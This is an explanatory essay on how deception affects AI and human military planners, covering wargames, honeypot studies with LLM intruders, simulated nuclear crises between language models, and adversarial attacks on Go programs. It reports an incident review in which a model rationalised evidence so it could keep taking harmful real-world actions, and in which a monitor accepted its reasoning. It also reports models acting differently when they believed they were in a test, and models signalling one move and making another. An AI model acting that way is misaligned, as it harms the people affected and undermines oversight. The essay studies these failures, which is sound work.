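A planner that computes its strategy has to know which of these models applies, because they lead to different instructions. If the display takes the enemy almost no resources, as with social media posts or scripted radio calls, the planner can ignore it, play the safe odds and limit its loss to the value of the game. If the display uses up divisions or bombers, the planner should move towards the threatened place, by an amount that depends on its sensors. In Hendricks and McAfee's revealing world it should send at least three-quarters of its force there, while in a very noisy one a cautious defender should send only a little more than half. If the planner has good reason to think the enemy commander reasons only a step or two ahead, it can do much better than the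 safe odds by acting on that assumption, but this makes it exploitable if the commander was only pretending to reason that way.

Such a planner's weak points are its inputs, meaning the payoffs, the list of targets and the estimate of what a fake costs. It also has to stay unpredictable. Knowing that the odds are 60 to 40 doesn't help an enemy, but an enemy who learns how the lottery came out can exploit the result. Programs that play poker and other games with hidden information work on this principle, but in war, unlike in poker, the players don't have a complete list of the rules.

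A planner built on a language model, by contrast, learns from what people have written, including a great deal by people who took one or two steps of strategic reasoning. If it has picked up their habits, it will tend to take a message literally at first, and it may favour whichever choice looks better on average. In one experiment that Crawford cites, a player who should have chosen each of two options half the time chose the more lucrative one 72 per cent of the time.

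Depth of reasoning seems to vary between models. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that as games become more complex, some models' play worsens about as much as people's does, but a reasoning model's play worsens much less. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes agents that reason at the same depth throughout a repeated game.

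A planner that always reasons to the same depth may be worse off than one that reasons shallowly. As *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) notes, a player who reasons further ahead can exploit one who doesn't. In Crawford's model, the deceiver sends whichever message fools the more common kind of defender, so against human generals it has to guess the proportions of Believers and Inverters. If the enemy staff uses a commercial language model, or one descended from it, the deceiver may not need to guess. It can put the same situation to its own copy a thousand times, with and without the false army, and count how often the copy sends the reserves to Calais.

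## Testing planners and people with decoys and feints

The owner of an AI planner can test deceptions on it before an enemy tries them, and can run the same tests on a human staff. The closest direct comparison between the two comes from a series of American wargames in the mid-2000s. Most of the other evidence comes from computer networks, where defenders have set decoys for both human and AI intruders.

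### What a fair test needs

A fair test gives the planner and the staff the same scenarios, each in a genuine and a staged version, because a planner that called everything a trick would score perfectly on staged scenarios alone. In the genuine version of a scenario based on 1944, an army in Kent is waiting to land at Calais. In the staged version, a deceiver has arranged the same radio traffic, landing craft and agents' reports to cover a landing in Normandy. The testers count missed deceptions, where the planner or staff accept staged evidence, and false alarms, where they dismiss genuine evidence.

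The testers also need to record both the planner's probabilities and where it sends its forces, because a planner can suspect a trick and still be right to guard Calais. The scenarios should be new, because language models have been trained on many histories of Fortitude and a scenario set in 1944 would partly test their memory.

Expert grading of plans isn't enough, since it didn't reveal that the CADET planning program ignored deception. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) compares that grading to a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

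Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, give a more formal reason for testing software against a staff. Call the enemy's true positions S, the software's estimate S′ and the staff's estimate S″. The obvious test is whether the software's error usually stays below an acceptable limit δ:

P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ

Here θ is the probability that the tester demands. But the error depends on the skill of the deceiver and the scouts as well as on the software, so a pass against a clumsy enemy means little. Kott and Milks ask instead whether the software usually comes closer to the truth than the staff does:

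P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

The software and the staff face the same deceiver, so the deceiver's skill has little effect on the comparison between them if a given trick harms both about equally. But a deceiver who knows which one they are facing will look for a trick that harms it more. A test of deception therefore also needs games in which the deceiver has practised against the software.

### Nine feints in a simulated city

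DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme from 2004 to 2008. Its software estimated what an enemy in a city battle would do next. One module predicted movements, while another looked for deception, partly by weighing what the enemy would have to give up to attempt a trick against what it would gain if the trick worked. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005 that compared this software with a human staff.

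In each game an officer commanded the simulated Blue force of 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 small teams of insurgents. A staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts helped the officer in half the games, and the software replaced them in the other half. The same officer played the same mission from the same starting positions both ways, several days apart, sometimes with the staff first and sometimes with the software. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents, the Red force, and moved as they liked. Nobody told them which kind of opponent they faced, and in interviews afterwards they couldn't tell.

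Both sides could see every unit on the map, as in chess, so Red could deceive only by moving real teams misleadingly. The experimenters chose this to keep things simple for an immature system, but it makes the result more useful here because the games tested whether the software and the staff could judge the purpose of movements they could already see. Satellites and phone data help least with that judgement.

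Red attempted nine feints. The software identified four of them and the staff three, so neither caught half. Ownby and Kott say the difference is not statistically significant. If the true rates were 44 and 33 per cent, testers would need about 300 feints for each, and so hundreds of pairs of games, to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the difference. Red also played freely each time, so the software and the staff may not have faced the same feints. Ownby and Kott give no count of false alarms, so the software may have been better at detecting feints or just more likely to label a move as one.

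The overall scores were also close. They combined progress towards the mission, enemy losses, and the avoidance of Blue and civilian casualties. In the nine pairs of games in the second experiment, officers averaged 75.5 points with the software and 72.3 with the staff, with a standard deviation of 10. Ownby and Kott put the significance of the difference at 81 per cent, below the usual standard of 95. Over both experiments the software won 11 of 18 pairs, and it would win at least that many by chance about a quarter of the time. The software had a much clearer lead in predicting where Red's teams would be up to half an hour later, with about half the staff's average error.

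In one game the software labelled an enemy team on Blue's flank as cowardly. The Blue commander left the flank as it was and kept advancing, and the team never attacked. Ownby and Kott count this as a success, but the experimenters had given some Red teams emotions to act out and had checked the software's labels against the players' own notes. The label was right because the team's acted timidity matched what it went on to do. A Red commander who knew that the software looked for cowardice could have had a capable team act timidly and then attack the exposed flank.

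Red's players couldn't try this because they didn't know when they were facing software. Keeping this from them was right for a comparison with the staff, but it also removed the main advantage a deceiver gets from studying a particular planner. The four feints out of nine are therefore weak evidence of how the software would have done against an enemy that had its own copy of it.

### Hidden enemies and fixed ideas

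Later RAID games took away the complete map. According to Kott and Milks, each side began with information on only about 20 to 25 per cent of the enemy, and after that Blue received only what its soldiers and sensors could plausibly have observed. To score an estimate, the experimenters drew circles around all the estimated enemy positions and enlarged them until they covered half of the real ones. A smaller radius meant a better estimate:

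| | Software | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Radius that 60 per cent of estimates achieved | 76 m or less | 115 m or less |
| Share of estimates with a radius of 50 m or less | 33.9 per cent | 9.6 per cent |

The software has a clear lead, though part of it may come from how the experimenters collected the data. The software logged positions every minute, while the staff entered a new estimate about every 15 minutes, so in a fast battle the staff's last estimate can be wrong even when the officers already know better. The measure also ignores the half of the enemy that each estimate located worst, which is where a well-hidden force would fall. Kott and Milks don't report how many feints or decoys either side recognised. The later games are therefore good evidence that software can find hidden troops better than a small staff, but they don't show whether decoys or feints fool it.

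Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, explain that the staffs did worse because officers often applied a pattern they had learned earlier and discounted evidence against it, which led to gross errors when Red changed its methods. The software had no experience or intuition to mislead it. The more often a staff's members conferred, the less accurate their picture of the enemy was. In one experiment from a separate DARPA programme, three of seven discussions improved a commander's understanding, two distracted the commander from something more important, and two strengthened a wrong interpretation.

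These observations fit the German failures of 1944, when staffs interpreted new evidence to suit an old expectation. The link with discussion is weaker, since a staff that is already confused may confer more. The software did not fixate, but it searched through possible moves by fixed rules, so this result may not hold for language models.

### People among network decoys

Researchers can run many more trials in computer security, where they know which machines are fake and can repeat an attack hundreds of times. Defenders set up honeypots, which are decoy computers or services. Because honeypots have no real use, anyone who accesses one is probably an intruder. Like a military planner, an intruder has limited resources and must choose which of many possible targets to attack.

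The Tularosa study tested more than 130 professional red teamers, people who break into networks to find weaknesses for the owners. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* describes how the experimenters separately controlled whether the network contained decoys and whether they mentioned deception to the participants. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) reports that decoys slowed and confused even experienced attackers. The warning had its own effect. According to the summary in *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), attackers who had heard that deception might be present made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

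Cordeiro and colleagues ran a smaller study that used a questionnaire instead of a live network. They gave 47 people, a mixture of professionals and competitors in hacking contests, material that contained both real weaknesses and deceptive elements. They report that deception cut participants' chance of identifying a real weakness by about 22 per cent on average.

In both studies, deception made people worse at dealing with what was real. A general warning seems to have added to this effect, because it gave the attackers a reason to doubt everything without indicating which things were fake. A commander might get some of the benefit of ambiguity-increasing deception just by letting the enemy learn that decoys are in use.

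### AI intruders

AI agents also waste effort on decoys. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) presents software for staging attacks on copies of real networks. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacked ten times without decoys and ten times against each of three decoy arrangements. It stole data in two of the ten attacks without decoys and in none of the other 30. Two successes are too few to prove that the decoys prevented theft, but the agent used between 88 and 92 per cent of its commands on the decoys.

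Singer and colleagues also tested scripted attackers, which are programs that follow a fixed strategy, and found that prior knowledge made a large difference. In a network modelled on the credit agency Equifax, one arrangement of decoys delayed an ordinary attacker by 49 per cent but an attacker that already knew the layout by only about 2.5 per cent. In another network the defenders leaked a false map, which slowed the well-informed attacker by 54.5 per cent on average. To slow an attacker with good intelligence, the defenders had to corrupt that intelligence as well as use decoys. The Allies did much the same in 1944 when they backed up dummy landing craft with Garbo's reports.

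A decoy's placement also matters. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small language model a real weakness to exploit, with decoys beside it. The model went straight for the weakness and never touched a decoy, although he ran only one session in each setting. He then closed the weakness and planted a false key where it had been. A different small model took the key in 19 of 20 sessions. Closing the weakness was enough to stop every theft, so the false key helped detect the intruder but added no protection. *AgentTrap* (2026) also places decoys beside the real target, which reduced successful attacks only from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent.

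An agent with a good route to its goal has no reason to explore, just as a planner with a satisfactory explanation has no reason to examine a stray report that suggests a different one. The bait worked when it lay where the agent was already going to look, much as the German staff was already watching Calais.

One of Ghifiardi's small models played a legitimate user and had the correct key in its instructions. It found the planted key, used that instead, and lost its access. This happened in a single run, but it suggests that a model may give extra weight to information that looks leaked. Deceivers have long exploited the same weakness in human intelligence officers.

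### A successful attack on the wrong target

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) moved intruders away from the real target instead of only distracting them. A language model read a web application's source code and planned decoys. When an intruder used a decoy or attacked a point the model had marked as vulnerable, a router sent all the intruder's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

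Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer Anthropic model, broke into the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without this defence and in 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies used in 2026, broke in on 20 of 40 tasks without the defence and on none with it, though only 31 of its defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, its break-ins fell from 15 to none. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's attack worked, but on the copy. The defence gave a capable attacker the wrong target, as Fortitude did with the German reserves.

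Roh and colleagues also planted false passwords and keys, so ARTEX's reports to its operators come close to testing how an intelligence analyst handles planted evidence. ARTEX recorded a planted secret as a finding in 37 of 110 valid runs. It questioned the secret in 7 of those runs and reported it as genuine in 30. In 20 of those 30, the attack had not worked even on the copy, so the operator would have learned only false information.

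ARTEX's doubts, when it expressed them, came from consistency checks. In one run it noticed that a service returned the same key whatever the request, even a request to contact a closed port. But it was poor at letting suspicion of one item affect how it judged others. In five runs it called one item a decoy and reported another planted secret as real. Once, after a failed login showed that an administrator's password was false, it still reported a key from the same file as genuine, whereas an experienced analyst would have distrusted the whole file.

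Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs. The instructions for both attackers advised them to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, and those for Opus also asked it to note any decoys. The attackers differed in model, in software and in how the researchers recorded what they reported, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The comparison does show that AI agents vary widely in how readily they pass on planted information, and an army could measure this before buying a planner.

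### Telling the agent what to look for

Cordeiro and colleagues' attack program, Rouxii, gives the clearest measurement of what a briefing can do. They ran two versions with the same tools, targets and three language models, each with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The default version received only the raw results of its probes. The briefed version also received a list of signs that give away known decoys and a rule for classifying them. For comparison, they ran two existing attack programs. Twelve rounds over eleven network layouts produced 1,544 reports.

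| | Default | Briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the data contained at least one telltale sign | 99.6 per cent | 99.6 per cent |
| Decoys recognised | 19 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Industrial-control decoys recognised | 11 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Genuine login service mistaken for a decoy | 4.9 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

The evidence was nearly the same in both versions, but the default models, which had no briefing, mostly failed to interpret it correctly. Their recognition was also uneven. Gemma, for example, identified all 48 decoys that imitated a remote-login service but none of the 288 others. The two existing programs, also without a briefing, recognised 11 and 16 per cent of the decoys and wrongly flagged about 19 per cent of the genuine login services they classified. The briefing both improved detection and reduced false alarms, so the models had not simply become more likely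 to label everything a decoy.

Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that framing, not evidence, limits detection. But the briefing described the known flaws of the decoys used in the test, which is closer to telling the planner what to look for than to changing its attitude. The result would help an army that has captured an enemy's inflatable tank and can describe its seams. It doesn't show that a planner would detect a new deception because someone had told it to watch for one.

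The industrial result has another weakness. Cordeiro and colleagues tested both real and false login services, but every industrial device in the test was a decoy, so a program that called all of them false would have scored 100 per cent. They therefore could not measure false alarms for industrial devices, where they found the study's largest improvement.

At the end of each run, the researchers asked the model for its next step, then gave it a general warning that the network contained decoys and asked again. The default version then chose to avoid 23 per cent of the targets it had been about to attack, whether real or false, and the briefed version avoided 40 per cent. The human attackers in the Tularosa study also held back after a warning. Adding a sentence about possible deception to an AI planner's instructions might likewise make the planner more cautious without making it more accurate.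 Testers could check this by including the warning in the genuine scenarios too.

### A false premise from its own side

A briefing can also cause a model to overlook evidence. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

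Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and real computers installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence alone, without the task history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but usually didn't during the task.

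Anthropic calls this behaviour biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and doesn't attribute it to the instructions alone. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted more possibility of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. German commanders similarly explained away the Normandy landing.

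No enemy deceived these models, and they had a task to finish, which gave them something like a motive. A planner that only estimates enemy intentions may have a weaker one than a planner that must revise a plan it has already recommended. Newer models also do better. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Still, the incidents give reason to doubt that AI planners will be free of the fixation that Kott and colleagues saw in human staffs. A deceiver might not need to plant the first wrong idea, because the planner's own side could supply it in the instructions.

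Anthropic's method would also work as a test of planners. Testers could show each report to a fresh copy of the planner that knows nothing of the current estimate, then compare the two interpretations. The copy would need the reports themselves rather than the planner's account, which could mislead it. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs read Mythos 5's reasoning and accepted its claim that the environment was simulated.

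### From networks to campaigns

Decoys in network tests are easier to detect than a staged army would be. An intruder can try a password and learn within seconds that it is false. A planner can send a reconnaissance flight, but the answer takes longer, the enemy may shoot the aircraft down, and the flight shows what the planner is worried about. Network decoys are also standard products with published flaws, while a false army group is usually a new creation. The 97 per cent figure from the Rouxii trials is therefore more relevant to plywood tanks and decoy drones, which armies make in quantity and enemies can inspect, than to a deception on the scale of Fortitude.

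Intruders in the network studies also have to judge whether a target is real, while a planner watching real bombers or divisions has to work out what they are for. Only the nine RAID feints tested that kind of judgement, and the software they tested has little in common with a modern language model. An intruder who falls for a decoy can turn back after a few minutes, but a reserve army that has moved to the wrong coast may need days or weeks to return, so a planner has to judge early and cannot quickly correct a mistake.

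An agent's behavior after it becomes suspicious seems more likely to carry over to military planning. ARTEX identified a false password but kept trusting the file that contained it. Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet and wrote that its next step would work whether or not the systems were real. Neither failure depended on anything specific to computer networks. An AI planner could make the same mistake by noting that one division on the map is probably false and still treating the other ten as real.

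A planner can also behave differently when it knows or guesses that it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulated repeats, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because wargames often include tricks, a planner might expect them and catch more than it would in a real war. Testers could reduce this effect by using many genuine scenarios and mixing test cases into the planner's ordinary work.

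The RAID design did not depend on the software of 2005, so an army could run the same paired games today with a language model in place of the old program, give Red time to study it, and count false alarms. The main expense would be people, because every game needs officers for both Blue and Red. A language model could play Red thousands of times for much less money, as models already play both sides in Kenneth Payne's simulated crises. But the results would then show how well one AI system deceives another.

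## Bluffs and false patterns in strategic games

Many military deceptions last for weeks, unlike an encounter with a network decoy, and the planner learns from the enemy's behaviour during that time. Games are useful for studying this because they last for many moves and researchers can replay them. Against opponents who mislead them, AI players have performed anywhere from very well to very badly, depending on how the player works.

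### Crying wolf

Conditioning is the oldest deception of this kind. Israel at first prepared for war each time Egypt held exercises near the Suez Canal in 1973, according to The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026). A US Army deception manual on the Federation of American Scientists website lists several other surprises that followed repeated false alarms.

Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, later explained the difficulty with two parrots, in a passage quoted by the Israeli think tank INSS (2024). A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue one predicts peace. The blue parrot is right for thousands of days in a row, so people believe it. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to Zeira, because neither parrot looks at any evidence and his analysts had plenty.

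A planner that learned only from past frequencies would consider an attack less likely after each harmless exercise. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next exercise is an attack after n harmless ones. That is about 8 per cent after ten exercises and 1 per cent after a hundred. But the formula does not account for the enemy choosing what each exercise will be.

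Suppose the planner instead assigns a 10 per cent probability to the enemy using the exercises to cover a later attack. An enemy with that plan would also hold harmless exercises first, so each one has a likelihood ratio of about 1. After a hundred of them, the probability is still about 10 per cent. It should fall only if the planner has reason to think the attack would have come by now.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

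Language models can explain this reasoning, but it is less clear that they follow it when forecasting an opponent's next move. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

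Each model led a fictional nuclear power. On every turn both models did the following, without seeing the other's choice:

1. They assessed the situation and how far they could trust the opponent's word.
2. They forecast the opponent's next action.
3. They chose a public signal, announcing what they would do, and a private action, which could be different.

The actions came from a ladder of 30 options running from surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory. Here is how often the models did what they had announced, and how well they forecast each other:

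| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7 per cent | 50.0 per cent | 75.3 per cent |
| Action was more aggressive | 17.8 per cent | 24.2 per cent | 9.9 per cent |
| Action was less aggressive | 10.5 per cent | 25.8 per cent | 14.8 per cent |
| Average forecasting error | 85 points | 149 points | 97 points |
| Forecast at least 200 points too low | 6 per cent | 8 per cent | 11 per cent |

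GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents, by 43 points on average, while Gemini overestimated them by 55. Claude had almost no bias.

The match rates are probably too high, because an action counts as matching if it falls within 50 points of the signal. Large-scale exercises score 40 points and a full-scale assault scores 80, so a model that announced exercises and then invaded, as the Soviet Union did with Czechoslovakia in 1968, would count as having done what it signaled.

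Claude's overall rate also obscures a difference between lower- and higher-scoring actions. For actions scoring below 200 points, it matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, where most of the options involve nuclear weapons, it went further than its signal 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see its recent signals and actions side by side, but Payne writes that they didn't adapt. Garbo earned German trust in much the same way, by sending true reports about less important matters.

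### Eighteen turns of restraint

The clearest case of conditioning came in a scenario called Regime Survival, in which GPT-5.2 played Gemini. Each model was told that defeat meant the end of its government, and the game had a limit of 20 turns. By Payne's account, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building up a pattern of threatening more than it did. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault.

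On turn 19 Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would make another conventional move, an all-out mobilisation scoring 100 points. It reasoned that GPT-5.2 regularly did less than it said it would and was afraid of Gemini's larger nuclear force. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which scores 725.

The game then ended in full strategic nuclear war, which GPT-5.2 hadn't chosen. In Payne's simulation, any action at the nuclear level has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the ladder, and GPT-5.2's action moved three steps, from 725 to 1000. Gemini's forecast was 625 points too low before the accident and 900 too low after it. Even without the accident, it would have been one of the worst forecasts possible.

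GPT-5.2 may not have planned any of this. On turn 19 it signaled 725, the same as its action, so it announced the strike truthfully, although Gemini could not see the signal until both had moved. It privately explained that it was losing on territory with almost no time left, and it called the strike a "matching move" against the nuclear attack it expected from Gemini. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, but he leaves open whether it did so on purpose. A change of mind near the deadline explains the record at least as well as a deliberate plan does. Either way, the effect on Gemini was the same, because a pattern can lull an opponent without being designed to.

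In a separate game against GPT-5.2, a scenario called First Strike Fear, Gemini wrote, "Their 'crying wolf' behaviour may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike." It then forecast only a nuclear threat (scored 350). GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (scored 950), which an accident again turned into full nuclear war. Payne concludes that Gemini saw the danger but could not build it into its forecast.

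That conclusion is plausible, but the design can't quite prove it. Each model had to name one predicted action and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. A model that put the chance of a strike at one in three would still have been right to name the threat as the most likely action. To find out whether Gemini gave weight to its own warning, Payne would have needed a probability for each option. A military planner that reports only the most likely enemy course of action has the same defect.

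The simulation also gave the models a partial memory. A panel listed the opponent's signals and actions for the last five turns. Major betrayals in which the opponent went further than it had signalled stayed in memory longer, fading by about 15 per cent a turn. Empty threats were not kept beyond those five turns, so a model facing GPT-5.2 mostly saw a short record of recent threats that GPT-5.2 had not carried out.

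The deadline seems to have mattered more than the pattern. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a time limit. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 in the open-ended games to 900 in the timed ones. Claude made the same mistake as Gemini in a 12-turn game. On turn 11, close to victory, it took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening, though it noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's caution. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. GPT-5.2 had shown restraint earlier in the game, when it still had turns left. A planner, like a staff officer, should try to find out when the enemy's time runs out.

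Twenty-one games are enough to show that this kind of mistake happens, but not how often. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of each scenario. All the players were models, so the tournament can't show that a human staff would have forecast better. The German and Israeli cases suggest that it might not have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released much stronger models since, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when Payne published. The results are best read as a warning about what to test for.

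### Bluffing against a calculated strategy

Poker programs deal with bluffs quite differently. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and an opponent with a worthless hand bets another $100. If the program folds, the bluffer gains $100. If the program calls, the bluffer loses $100. A program that calls half of such bets gives the bluffer this average gain:

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0

If the opponent first plays 200 honest hands to build a reputation, the program still calls half the time, and the bluff still earns nothing. A player who had learned from those 200 hands to call only one bet in five would lose $60 on average to each bluff. The program wins less than it could against predictable opponents in return for this safety, as does the defender who guards Calais 60 per cent of the time.

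In a real game the odds are much harder to find. In one successful method, counterfactual regret minimisation, a program plays against itself, works out after each hand how much better or worse each alternative would have done, and shifts towards the better ones. Over many hands its average strategy approaches equilibrium, where no opponent can gain by changing tactics. Libratus, a program that used this method, beat top professionals at two-player Texas hold'em.

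For a long time such methods could not handle games with much more hidden information than poker. In Texas hold'em an opponent holds one of 1,326 possible hands, so a program can keep track of them all. In Stratego, a board game modelled on war, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and the opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights. A research effort published in 2022 spent millions of dollars on Stratego and still fell short of the best humans.

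*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to surpass the best human players. Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to his play, paid him extra for each win, and gave him time between games to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

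The results in Barrage Stratego, a version with only eight pieces per side, are even more relevant to deception because good play involves more bluffing. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three players who had each won the Barrage world championship twice.

A human may bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong. One part of Ataraxos estimates which hidden piece is which from the moves so far. It learned to do this from games Ataraxos played against itself. Ataraxos bluffs in those games too, so the estimate already allows for how often a strong player would advance a weak piece like that. The program then samples many possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move under them, adjusts its move probabilities based on the results, and uses them to pick a move at random. The whole calculation takes a little over a second. A military planner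 has no such estimate of the chance that the enemy staged what it sees.

An opponent can't condition Ataraxos from one game to the next either, because the program doesn't learn from its opponents. If Niemeijer had played the same opening ten times and broken the pattern in the eleventh game, the program would have played that game as if it were the first.

This strength depends on conditions that only a game provides. The rules never change, and both players know which 40 pieces are on each side. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games in a week, for a few thousand dollars, because its developers wrote a simulator that runs millions of moves a second. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

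Newer programs have gone beyond board games but still have this limit. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for an online game in which players manoeuvre armies in real time and see only part of the map. It beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The game is closer to command in war than Stratego is, but the program still learned from an exact copy of the game it would play.

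### Tricks that beat the best Go programs

A program that plays at a superhuman level can still be vulnerable to deception. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. Both players see the whole board, so a player can deceive an opponent only by leading it to misjudge the position.

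Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query the copy for its move in any position. It first learned to win by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched few or no moves ahead. Wang and colleagues added a simple rule that stopped it, then trained the attacker again.

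The second trick was much harder to stop. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it far stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

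The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, and its trick depends on a mistake that people don't make. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned the trick without a computer's help. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat anyone.

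KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to the program's training, and the original attacker stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each. One of the figures below comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
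|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trick (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65 per cent |
| The same program, searching further | 65,536 | 27 per cent |
| Training on more examples (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56 per cent |
| Nine rounds of new attacks and new training | 65,536 | 42 per cent |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78 per cent |

The attackers mostly won with variations on the ring that a human would find very similar but the program treated as new. Another attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 program when KataGo searched 512 positions, using an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

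After the nine rounds of training, however, the program lost only a few games in a hundred to the attacks it had already met. Tseng and colleagues trained another new attacker that won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Defending against a known trick took little effort compared with finding one, but the defender has to close every gap in advance because an attacker needs only one.

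The cause of this weakness in KataGo is uncertain. Changing the type of neural network didn't remove it, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the training. A program that practises only against itself rarely encounters positions that a sensible player would never create. If the training is the cause, Ataraxos may have similar gaps, since it also learned by playing itself. Sixty games of Stratego against humans would probably not reveal them. Go enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for about three years before a specially trained attacker found the ring trick. In theory, perfect self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but the Go results show that a real program can fall far short of that and still beat every human who plays normally.

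### Where war differs from the games

Payne's 21 games are statistically the weakest of these results, but they are the most relevant to current military software. Of these players, his language models most resemble the planners that armies are now buying. Thunderforge also uses language models, and such a planner would read an enemy's record and forecast from it, as Gemini did, which makes it open to conditioning.

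Ataraxos resembles the planner that computes safe odds in the Calais and Normandy game, but it relies on conditions that don't hold in war. A Stratego player can disguise a piece but can't add one, because both sides start with the same 40. The Allies added fictitious divisions to Patton's army group. A planner trained against itself in a simulated war would learn how often to expect a bluff from an enemy who shared its aims, weapons and list of options, but a real enemy might share none of these. An army also can't play 163 million realistic campaigns, because no simulator accurately models morale, supply, politics and weapons not yet used in battle.

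KataGo resembles a planner that searches through moves from a known position, like the simulation stage of COA-GPT. The attack on it relied on conditions that a wartime deceiver would rarely have. The attacker played a huge number of practice games against an exact copy, saw the whole board, and could lose any number of games. An enemy general may get one attempt against a planner whose inputs are only partly visible. The closest military equivalent would be a planner built on a commercial model, which an enemy could buy and practise on, but that planner would probably combine the model with private data and instructions. Wang and colleagues' attacker won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two strong Go programs it had not practised on. The human expert who understood the trick did much better against other programs, because he could adjust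 it as he played.

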